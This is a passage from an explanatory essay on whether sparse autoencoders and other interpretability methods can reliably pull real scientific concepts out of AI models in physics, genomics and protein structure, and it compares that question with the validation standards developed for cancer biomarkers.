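Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. They created 3,200 "true" features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together about 20 of them. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real networks. They then trained four leading SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 features. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data, a measure called explained variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

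An SAE can reconstruct its input well and still miss most features, because a small share of features accounts for most of the activity. In this data set, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all activity, and the SAEs recovered almost only common features. This is a problem for discovery because a concept that specialists have overlooked is more likely to be rare than common.

Rarity explains only part of the poor recovery. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another design recovered only 3 of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations would only make recovery harder.

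They then compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. In the first kind, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the weights that determine when each feature is active stayed fixed at random values. In the third, called soft-frozen, each direction started out random and could turn by at most 37 degrees during training.

| Measure | What it tests | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
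|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Share of the variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | Whether a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | Whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a topic | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The probing result is the least surprising, because an SAE with 73,728 features will have some that match any given concept by chance.

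The near-ties are less damning than they look because they depend mostly on the soft-frozen SAEs, which are not very random. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can get much closer to a useful target than any random direction is likely to be. The strictly frozen SAEs did clearly worse on some measures, with reconstruction and editing scores both about 0.6. With random activation weights, only around 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

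So training an SAE achieves something, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A team that announces a new concept could train a soft-frozen SAE on the same activations and check whether it yields equally convincing concepts.

### Different seeds, different features

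Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. If the features were already in the model, changing the seed should have little effect on which features the SAE finds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in the random seed, then matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart. On the much smaller Pythia-160m, 42% did. Even when they trained SAEs on Pythia-160m with nine different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

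Many of these unmatched features are easy to interpret, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. One unmatched feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the second SAE had no similar feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more overlap in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The higher overlap may be due partly to their smaller dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and partly to their less strict matching rule.

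Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for each stable one to allow for their rarity. Unstable features more often responded to superficial things like fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

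But the unstable features weren't just noise. Their individual directions changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Similarly, two surveyors can map every point in the same field using different axes, one pair running north–south and east–west and the other running diagonally. A scientist who names a single unstable feature may be naming something like one surveyor's axis, a direction that comes from the tool and not from the model.

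Retraining the SAE with ten or twenty seeds takes little compute and helps check whether the tool made the concept. A concept that appears with only one seed deserves little trust. Reappearing across seeds is weaker evidence in a concept's favour. A feature for the purple stain, for example, would probably appear with every seed because the tint is strong and present on every slide.

### Testing thousands of features at once

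The statistical fault that produced the dead salmon result is the easiest to correct. Suppose a team tests 10,000 features for a link with relapse, 100 of them are really linked, and the test detects 80 of those. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, 495 of the other 9,900 will also pass by chance. The team would report 575 features, and 86% of them would be false.

Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Holland and colleagues did for their medical features, keeps out nearly all the false ones but also loses many real ones with modest effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, instead controls the false discovery rate. The team chooses the share of false findings it will tolerate, *q*, and then:

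1. sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the *k*th smallest with *k* × *q* / *m*;
3. finds the largest *k* for which the p-value is no greater than that number, and reports the first *k* features.

Suppose a team tests 10,000 features with a *q* of 0.1, and the last p-value to qualify is the 60th, at 0.0006. If all 10,000 features were useless, about six would have p-values that small. So roughly six of the 60 reported features are false, which is the 10% the team agreed to tolerate.

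The procedure needs fine-grained p-values, which are hard to get from random copies of the network. With 100 random copies, no p-value can be lower than 1/101, and in this example the procedure would select no features unless about 1,000 of them reached that minimum. Random copies are better suited to testing an analysis as a whole than to picking out individual features.

The usual guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, whereas SAE features overlap and compete. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a method designed for correlated variables, called knockoffs. Each feature gets an artificial twin, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features. The computer creates the twins without using the outcome, so they have no information about it beyond what the real features provide. A regression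 then predicts the outcome from all the features and twins together, and each feature receives the score

*W* = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its twin|

If a feature is useless, its twin is as likely as the feature to get the larger weight, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The negative scores therefore show how many of the positive ones are due to luck. The method picks the lowest cut-off *t* at which

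(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

and reports every feature with a score of *t* or more.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features on the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method cannot handle more features than sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With *q* at 0.1, the cut-off was 0.158 and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is just under 0.1 and 13/129 is just over.

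Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The 75% claim does not follow, because a feature can also fail when another feature carries the same information, or when 4,096 sentences are too few to detect a weak link. Enkhbayar describes the features with strongly negative scores as "actively misleading", but the method works only because useless features are expected to score below zero half the time. The guarantee is approximate here because the twins came from a bell-shaped distribution, while SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. The filter also discarded 98% of the dictionary and, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, may have removed rare but important features.

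Even a perfect correction shows only that a feature is linked to sentiment, and random networks also contain such features.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A concept can pass all these tests and still play no part in the model's answers. For example, suppose a network stores a number twice, in positions A and B, and computes its output from B alone. A probe on A predicts the output perfectly, but changing A does not change the output. Because A and B are always equal on natural inputs, observing their values cannot show which one the network uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that correlations, probes and similar statistics do not always determine even the direction of the effect that changing a feature would have.

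Researchers therefore need to intervene. Besides setting a feature to zero or to its average value, which they call ablation, they can steer the model by adding some amount of the feature's direction to the activations and seeing whether the output moves as its name suggests. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each activation, gives a quick estimate of both. The estimated effect is the average over inputs of

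(change to the activations) · (gradient of the output)

and the computer can calculate it for every feature in one backward pass through the network per input.

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with probes on four language models and eleven tasks, such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They first selected features with a statistical importance test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In the Turkey example, ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across the selected features, the gradient estimate was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect that a probe implied, and small amounts of steering confirmed that the gradient was right. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases,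 compared with 17% to 35% for probes.

That last comparison somewhat overstates the gradient's advantage over the probes. The probes used only the final word, so they predicted no change for features that act earlier in the sentence, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. But probes that averaged over all the words still overestimated the effects. The gradient's estimate was also badly off for most features when the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest natural activation.

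Ablation can also make a concept that the network uses look unimportant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which A and B again both copy the input, but the output is on if either of them is on. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output on. "The network works through A" and "the network works through B" therefore fit the ablations equally well, and neither explanation is simpler. Researchers can get further by forcing A or B on while the input is off. The output comes on in both cases, which only an explanation that includes both A and B predicts.

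The problem also occurs in real networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. Nobody can search a model with billions of weights that completely, so a team that finds one explanation rarely knows how many others would have worked as well. This matters more to someone who wants to learn from the model than to someone who wants to control it, because the competing explanations might suggest different biology.

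A successful intervention is still evidence only about the model. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated SAE features in Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT, and mapped 96,892 effects of one feature on another. The map's predictions of whether turning down a gene would raise or lower the activity of others matched laboratory experiments 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Kendiukhov attributes this to the models having learned which genes are active together. The tool probably did not cause Geneformer's earlier failure on gene control either, because that failure persisted when Kendiukhov repeated the analysis with cells from more tissues.

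### A protein model and its controls

Biology also provides some of the better evidence that SAEs find more than their own artifacts. RumiFold is a general-purpose language model trained to predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions about them. It receives each protein from ESM-C, a separate protein model, and builds an internal record of it that it uses to write answers. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on that record. When they replaced the record with the SAE's reconstruction, the accuracy of the answers fell only from 0.781 to 0.774, so the features had kept most of what the model uses.

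The features were compared with thousands of Swiss-Prot annotations covering 100,000 proteins. A feature received a label only if it predicted the annotation on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Under this rule, 13.7% of the features received a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained dictionary. If chance produces labels at the same rate in both, about one in twelve of RumiFold's labels is false.

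This gap is much wider than the one Korznikov and colleagues found, for at least two reasons. The Swiss-Prot annotations existed before anyone looked at the features, whereas a language model can find a description to suit almost any set of passages. An untrained dictionary is also a weaker baseline than a soft-frozen one, which gets most of the benefit of training. Nobody has yet reported how a soft-frozen SAE performs on RumiFold.

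Lu and colleagues also ran an SAE on RumiFold's input from ESM-C, and 21.3% of the features got a label. The input already contained plenty of biology that could be labelled, just as the word embeddings contained geography, so we can't credit RumiFold with working out all of the 13.7%. Folding seems to add detail about where a protein does its work. Of 69 types of active site, 7 had a feature of their own in the input, 13 did in RumiFold's record, and 19 did after further training on protein function.

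They intervened on the record but did not ablate or steer any of these SAE features. When they replaced the amino acids that carry out an enzyme's chemistry, the model stopped calling the protein an enzyme in 32% of 1,448 cases, compared with 3% when they replaced the same number of amino acids elsewhere. Restoring the original record at just the catalytic positions brought back 90% of the lost answers, while restoring it at other positions brought back 3%.

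Steering gave less clear results. Adding a direction for "RNA binding" to the record made the model attribute that function to 76% of proteins that lack it, while a random direction of the same size never did. For "ATP binding" the figure was only 9%, and the edits also disrupted much of the rest of the answer. Removing a function's direction had little effect, and the model still reported the function for 88% of the proteins that have it. Each direction is apparently one of several that carry the same information, like A and B in the invented network.

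## Can a model predict well without holding a true account of the world?

Even if the data contain no confounders and the tool's output exactly matches what the model computes, the extracted concept can still be wrong about the world, because a model can predict well without representing whatever produces the data. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. But the ellipses did not explain why planets move that way, or why tides rise and stones fall. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained all of these, and Kepler's ellipses follow from it.

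Planetary motion is a good test case. Researchers can train a network to predict orbits and then check whether it has learned anything like Newton's law.

### Looking for Newton in an orbit model

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

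To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, they used a test they call an inductive bias probe. It is not a probe in the earlier sense of a classifier trained on activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data fit several. A physicist who sees a few measurements of an unfamiliar quantity will try to explain it by mass, distance and velocity, and a model that has learned mechanics should lean the same way. The test has five steps:

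1. The researchers choose a candidate account of the world and list the facts that matter under it, called the state. For a planet and its sun, these are their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a small data set in which the output depends only on the state.
3. They fine-tune the model on this data set, which means training it a little further, and record its predictions for other inputs.
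4. They go back to the original model and repeat this with new invented data sets, 100 in all.
5. They check whether inputs with similar states tend to get similar predictions, and inputs with different states different ones. As a benchmark, they run a simple learner that receives the true state.

The orbit transformer did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

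Vafa and colleagues then tried a real quantity, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives it as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the forces it predicted. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. When they did the same with the simple learner, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

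Milder versions of the problem appeared in two simpler worlds. One is a counter that moves left or right along a line of five positions. The other is Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. The transformers' top predictions were legal moves 100% of the time on the line and 99.9% of the time in Othello. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. On the line, the corresponding scores were 0.48 and 0.68, and other types of network did better.

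When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the Othello board, it often got some of the discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had apparently kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

### Was the test fair?

Fine-tuning changes the model, so a failure afterwards may not show what the original model held. The Othello results partly support this objection. The trained transformer's inductive bias scores were no better than those of an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both learned to predict which player had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The original training had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues point out that networks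 with better scores tended to learn such tasks better. The scores therefore measure something, but a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

One difficulty with the force test is that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so no model could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing the force at two points in each test system. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal the masses, and the formula was still nonsense. Symbolic regression will find some formula even for noise, so the formulas show that the predicted forces followed no simple law, but probably not that the transformer had learned five strange laws of gravity.

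*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest reply, blaming the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. Neighbouring bins began training with unrelated random numbers, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only partially, and the best linear map from its symbols to true positions had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents distance inaccurately will struggle to find a law that depends on it.

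Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the task in which they gave the network the coordinates directly, and they added a little noise during training so that it learned to recover from its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

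So a transformer can learn something close to Newton's account, and the original failure was not inevitable. But the network given 100 positions predicted better than the one given two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A team that picked the most accurate model and interpreted it perfectly would find ellipses, which are a real regularity but would fail as soon as a second heavy planet disturbed the orbit. Liu and colleagues also knew to try two positions because two are enough under Newton's law. A team looking for an unknown law would not have that information.

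The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since somebody has to propose an account of the world before testing for it. The probe can show that a model is biased towards a known law, but it cannot identify what an unfamiliar model has found.

### Genes that are active together

Co-expression, the tendency of certain genes to be active in the same cells, is biology's equivalent of the ellipse. Genes A and B can be co-expressed because A switches on B, B switches on A, or a third gene switches on both. The correlation can be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, biologists reduce A's activity and see whether B's changes.

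Kendiukhov built an atlas of features from Geneformer and scGPT, the single-cell models described earlier, and applied this test to Geneformer. The atlas showed that both models had clearly learned a lot of organised biology. SAEs trained on every layer yielded 82,525 features in Geneformer, of which 52.4% matched at least one entry in databases of biological processes and gene interactions. In scGPT they yielded 24,527 features, of which 31.0% matched. The features in Geneformer's first layer fell into groups with themes such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. Later layers had broader themes, such as how cells specialise.

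The perturbation data came from leukaemia cells in which biologists had used a technique called CRISPRi to turn down one gene at a time. Kendiukhov took 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors, and ran 20 treated cells for each through Geneformer. For 92 of the 100, at least one feature changed significantly compared with untreated cells, so Geneformer's features do respond to the perturbations. For a transcription factor, the features that change should also match the genes it controls. As reported earlier, they did so for only 3 of the 48, or 6%, which fell short of Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success.

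An SAE trained on cells from more tissues raised the count from 3 to 5 of 48. None of the original three was among the five, which suggests that many of these matches arose by chance.

The test is demanding because turning down a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which leaves few chances for a match. Still, a companion study of both models' attention weights, which govern how much each gene's representation draws on the others, also found co-expression but not regulation. The most likely explanation is that the models learned what their training rewarded, which was predicting missing or later entries in a cell's record of gene activity. That task doesn't require information about which gene controls which.

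### Inventing the biology to know the answer

Nobody has a complete list of which genes control which in real cells. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, therefore simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known control network. They trained scGPT from scratch on undisturbed cells, then attached a second network and trained the pair to predict the effect of turning each gene up or down. They used attribution scores to measure how much disturbing one gene contributed to the predicted activity of every other gene, and could compare these scores with the true network.

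They also built 999 rewired networks, in which each gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. One set of attribution scores matched the true network better than it matched almost all of the rewired ones. The match was modest, and these scores did not show whether a gene raised or lowered the activity of its targets.

To imitate a real laboratory's position, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then supposed that an analyst knows the true connections only for the six genes that respond most to each disturbance. The attribution scores easily beat randomly chosen targets and shuffled disturbances, but they matched the true network no better than rewired ones. The scores had picked out genes that respond strongly, without separating the direct targets from the rest. An analyst who ran only the two easier comparisons could have mistakenly claimed to have discovered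 a control network.

The same study found that attribution worked better on real cells. When models identified types of blood and brain cell, it picked out the known marker genes far better than ranking genes by activity did. For blood cell subtypes, the attributed genes matched the markers more closely when the model's answer was correct. Recognising a cell type depends on which genes are active together, so a model that has learned only this co-expression can identify cell types for good biological reasons.

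### ATP in a pocket that is gone

Models of protein structure allow a more direct check, because chemists can predict what should happen when a binding site disappears. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts a protein's shape and the position of a small molecule attached to it. Given the binding site, it places the molecule within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position in over 93% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with about 60% for an established physics-based program.

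Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in place. They replaced all 11 amino acids that touch it, in three ways:

| Change to the 11 amino acids | Expected effect | Share of time ATP stays bound in a physics simulation |
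|---|---|---|
| None | ATP binds | 0.61 |
| All become glycine, the smallest amino acid | Most of the attraction disappears | 0.42 |
| All become phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | The pocket fills up | 0.00 |
| Each becomes an amino acid with very different properties | Attraction turns to repulsion | 0.00 |

All four models kept ATP in place after the change to glycine. This may not be an error, since the simulation suggests that ATP would still bind quite often. The other two changes are better tests, and the models mostly kept ATP in or near the old pocket after those too, sometimes with its atoms overlapping those of the protein. Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes on 285 other complexes with AlphaFold 3. For each change, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

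Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models rely heavily on the sequences of related proteins and on templates from known structures. A database search will probably find the same relatives after 11 changes, so the models can still place ATP where it sits in those relatives. This works well for natural proteins, because evolution has removed most of those with ruined binding sites. The models did show some sensitivity to chemistry. When the researchers swapped ATP's negative tail for one with three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and another of the models moved the molecule partly out of the pocket.

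Whole proteins show a similar pattern. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible. On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins after 40% of the sequence was replaced. Its predictions also changed little for 15 proteins known to switch folds, even with mutations in the regions that cause the switch. ESMFold, which does not use related sequences, was much more sensitive, though Feldman and colleagues could not say whether its new structures were right. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that Boltz-2, a later model of the same kind, was about as limited as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how single mutations deform a protein.

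Suppose a team finds an "ATP-binding" feature in one of these models. It is active on the right proteins and reappears with every seed, and ablating it stops the model from placing ATP. The feature could meet all these conditions and actually mean "resembles a known family of ATP-binding proteins". It would then be faithful to an accurate model but still be a shortcut. To tell the two meanings apart, the team needs proteins that fit only one of them, such as a member of the family without a working pocket, and an independent way to determine whether those proteins bind ATP.

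### When an older method does as well

A large model may sometimes hold little that simpler methods lack. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models that had learned from unlabelled DNA (*Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, cited in Orvieto, 2026, *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*). On major gene-regulation tasks, the probes offered no substantial advantage over machine-learning methods from the previous decade. An earlier benchmark, *DART-Eval* (2024), found that such models did especially badly on counterfactual questions, such as what happens when a DNA letter changes, and fell well behind models trained from scratch for the task.

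These results concern older models trained on DNA alone, and don't apply to AlphaGenome, which learned from laboratory measurements. But they suggest an easy check to run before searching for superhuman concepts. If a small model trained on the same task predicts equally well, we have less reason to think that the large one has learned something about the task that people have missed.

### Would more data close the gap?

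More data of the same kind will remove a shortcut only if the shortcut makes predictions less accurate. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, extra training data gave the network a better map of positions, with diminishing returns at the scale Vafa and colleagues had used. But even a perfect map would not have been enough for it to learn Newton's law, because the network that received exact coordinates and a long history still fitted ellipses. An ellipse fits the orbit of a single planet exactly, but it would not fit the orbits of heavy planets that pull on one another. The variety of the data is therefore likely to matter more than the amount, and *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports that how well such models generalise depends heavily on the distribution of their training data, as well as on their size and design.

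Posner and colleagues argue that researchers cannot extract explanatory structure after training unless something in the training encouraged it. The two-position limit is one example of such encouragement, and developers of protein models have tried another. Boltz-2 applies simple physical rules, such as pushing atoms apart, while it builds a structure. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 as better at predicting structures. A rule against overlapping atoms makes a predicted structure more plausible, but it does not alone enable the model to recognize when a molecule should no longer bind.

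For gene regulation, Kendiukhov recommends training models from the start to predict the results of experiments that disturb genes. This makes sense because such experiments distinguish cases that look the same in co-expression data, but the results from simulated cells suggest that it may not be enough. The model in that test was trained on disturbances of all 128 genes, yet its attribution scores matched the true network much less well than a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed cells did. The model had learned only part of the information in the data. The match improved as training went on, so a better model might learn more.

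Experiments that disturb one gene at a time also can't always distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. If gene A controls B and B controls C, turning down A also changes C, even though A never acts on C directly. To tell them apart, biologists may have to hold B steady while they turn down A, or measure the cell before the effect spreads.

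## Which validation standards did omics adopt, and how do they carry over to extracted concepts?

A new drug has to pass a series of trials before doctors can prescribe it, starting with safety and ending with benefit. Biomarkers had no such series when the omics machines arrived. In *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (2001), Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues proposed one for tests that screen healthy people for cancer. They wrote it with the Early Detection Research Network in mind, a programme that the US National Cancer Institute had just set up to coordinate biomarker laboratories. Each of its five phases answers a question that the one before leaves open:

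1. Exploration. Researchers compare tumours with other tissue and rank the molecules that differ. Some will look good by chance, so Pepe and colleagues advise repeating the comparison on new tissue.
2. Clinical assay. The researchers develop a test for something easy to collect, such as blood, and check that it separates people with cancer from people without. These patients already have a diagnosis, so a pass doesn't show that the test can find cancer early.
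3. Stored samples. The researchers go back to blood that people gave while apparently healthy, and compare those who later developed cancer with those who did not. They also use this phase to set the cut-off.
4. Prospective screening. They test healthy people and examine everyone who tests positive. This shows what kinds of tumour the test finds and how many false alarms it raises.
5. Cancer control. They assign people at random to screening or no screening and count the deaths in each group.

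A marker can look much weaker in phase 3 than in phase 2. Pepe and colleagues describe tests on stored blood from men who later developed prostate cancer. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of men who did not develop the disease, the marker PSA detected roughly 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. A phase 2 study would have reported only the 80%. The ovarian protein pattern of 2002 had not passed any phase beyond phase 2 when its discoverers proposed trying it on the general population.

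Phase 5 is needed because early detection doesn't always help. The treatment may not work, or the test may find tumours that would never have caused harm. These trials need very many participants, because researchers must observe about 650 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths from a cancer, and few healthy people die of any one cancer within a few years.

Regulators now use three terms for what a test's developers must show. Analytical validity means the test measures the molecule accurately and repeatably. Clinical validity means the result tracks the disease or outcome in the intended patients. Clinical utility means patients do better when doctors use the test. Kim and colleagues say developers must demonstrate these in order and cannot infer them from the discovery data.

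All three depend on the context of use, a statement of who will take the test and what decision it will inform. Suppose doctors biopsy every woman with a suspicious breast lesion. A blood marker that wrongly flagged 75% of the women without cancer would still spare the other 25% a biopsy, and could be worth having if it caught 98% of the cancers. In ovarian cancer screening, the same false-positive rate would be far too high, and one proposed ceiling is 2%. *The human proteome* (Vidal, Chan and colleagues, 2012) reports that a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health urged researchers to specify the intended use as early as possible.

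### Collecting samples before the outcome

Many of the false markers came from studies that collected or processed the cases' samples differently from the controls'. The PRoBE study design (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation) makes this hard to do, even by accident. Researchers enrol people from the population that would take the test, collect everyone's samples under one protocol and store them. Once some participants have fallen ill, the researchers draw cases and controls at random from the group and send their samples to the laboratory under codes that hide which is which. By then they must have fixed the marker, including any formula that combines several measurements, and written down the lowest performance they will accept.

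Nobody knows who will fall ill when the blood is collected, so staff can't handle the future cases' samples differently. Hiding which samples are cases also keeps the laboratory from running all the controls first, as the ovarian team did in one experiment. The random draw removes the bias that arises when researchers compare very sick patients with unusually healthy volunteers.

PRoBE would help with the purple stain only if its protocol also required one laboratory to stain all the slides, or both hospitals to use the same recipe. Otherwise, even if both hospitals stored every slide before anyone relapsed, the referral centre's slides would still be more purple and its patients more likely to relapse.

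Testing candidate markers on stored samples has proved an effective way to filter out weak ones. *Ovarian cancer screening*, a review, describes a study of 35 of the most promising markers for ovarian cancer. The study used blood that 118 women had given in the six months before their diagnosis, and blood from 951 women of similar age without the disease. The best marker was CA125, the older marker that the others were meant to improve on, with a sensitivity of 86%. The next best reached 73%. In later work, a panel of 28 markers did no better than CA125 alone.

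### A locked test and a bright line

The Duke trials prompted the Institute of Medicine's 2012 report, which concentrates on what must happen before an omics test can influence treatment. The Institute requires researchers to lock the test, fix in writing every step that processes the raw data, and then validate that exact procedure. *OMICS-based personalized oncology* explains that the report draws a "bright line" separating the discovery and validation of a test from the evaluation of its clinical utility. A team that changes a cut-off after validating its test has a new test, and must validate it again before evaluating its clinical utility.

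McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*, turned such recommendations into a checklist of 30 points, which the National Cancer Institute planned to use when reviewing proposals. It covers the samples, the laboratory method, the model, the design of the trial, and ethics and law. Several of its points would have caught failures described earlier:

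- Check whether the batch, the instrument or the operator could explain the link between the measurements and the outcome.
- Confirm that the locked algorithm is identical to the version for which its developers claimed good performance.
- Show that the algorithm works on one patient at a time. An adjustment that compares each batch with the others, like the one in the tumour microbe study, can't do this without further work.
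- Search journals for criticisms and retraction notices, and make sure someone has answered every question.

Two other checklists set out what researchers should report. REMARK covers studies of whether a tumour marker predicts patients' outcomes, and TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, including those built by machine learning. The items to report include how the team chose its patients and how it built and tested the model. A fully reported study can still have a confounder that invalidates its result, but readers can look for it without the forensic work that the Duke signatures required.

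### A blood signal in 142,000 people

It is hard to say how much these standards have improved research. EDRN's *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design* states that biomarker researchers have widely accepted the phases, but EDRN developed them itself. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that studies of small molecules and fats in the blood often still merge the phases and seldom address clinical utility. Even if false claims became less common, it would be hard to credit the standards, because sample sizes have grown and measuring instruments have improved over the same years.

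With these standards, researchers can say precisely what a marker has and hasn't been shown to do. A recent example is Galleri, a blood test made by Grail. It checks DNA fragments in the blood for patterns of methylation, a chemical tagging of DNA that differs in cancer. In the NHS-Galleri trial, about 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77 gave blood at up to three yearly visits. The researchers tested the blood of a randomly chosen half and stored the rest. Grail paid for the trial, and an independent academic group ran it.

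The blood test detects a genuine signal. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports a specificity of 99.5% to 99.6% across the three rounds. For more than 90% of the cancers it found, the test correctly predicted where in the body the cancer had started. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that about half the people who tested positive had cancer. But the test missed most cancers, catching 27% to 37% of them depending on the round. Among the 12 cancer types the trial focused on, it caught 48% to 63%.

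The benefit is much less certain. The researchers had hoped to reduce stage 3 and 4 diagnoses in those 12 types by 20%. *Effect of Screening with Multicancer Early-Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate 1.03 times that of the untested group. The 95% interval was 0.92 to 1.14, well above the 0.80 that a 20% fall would have produced.

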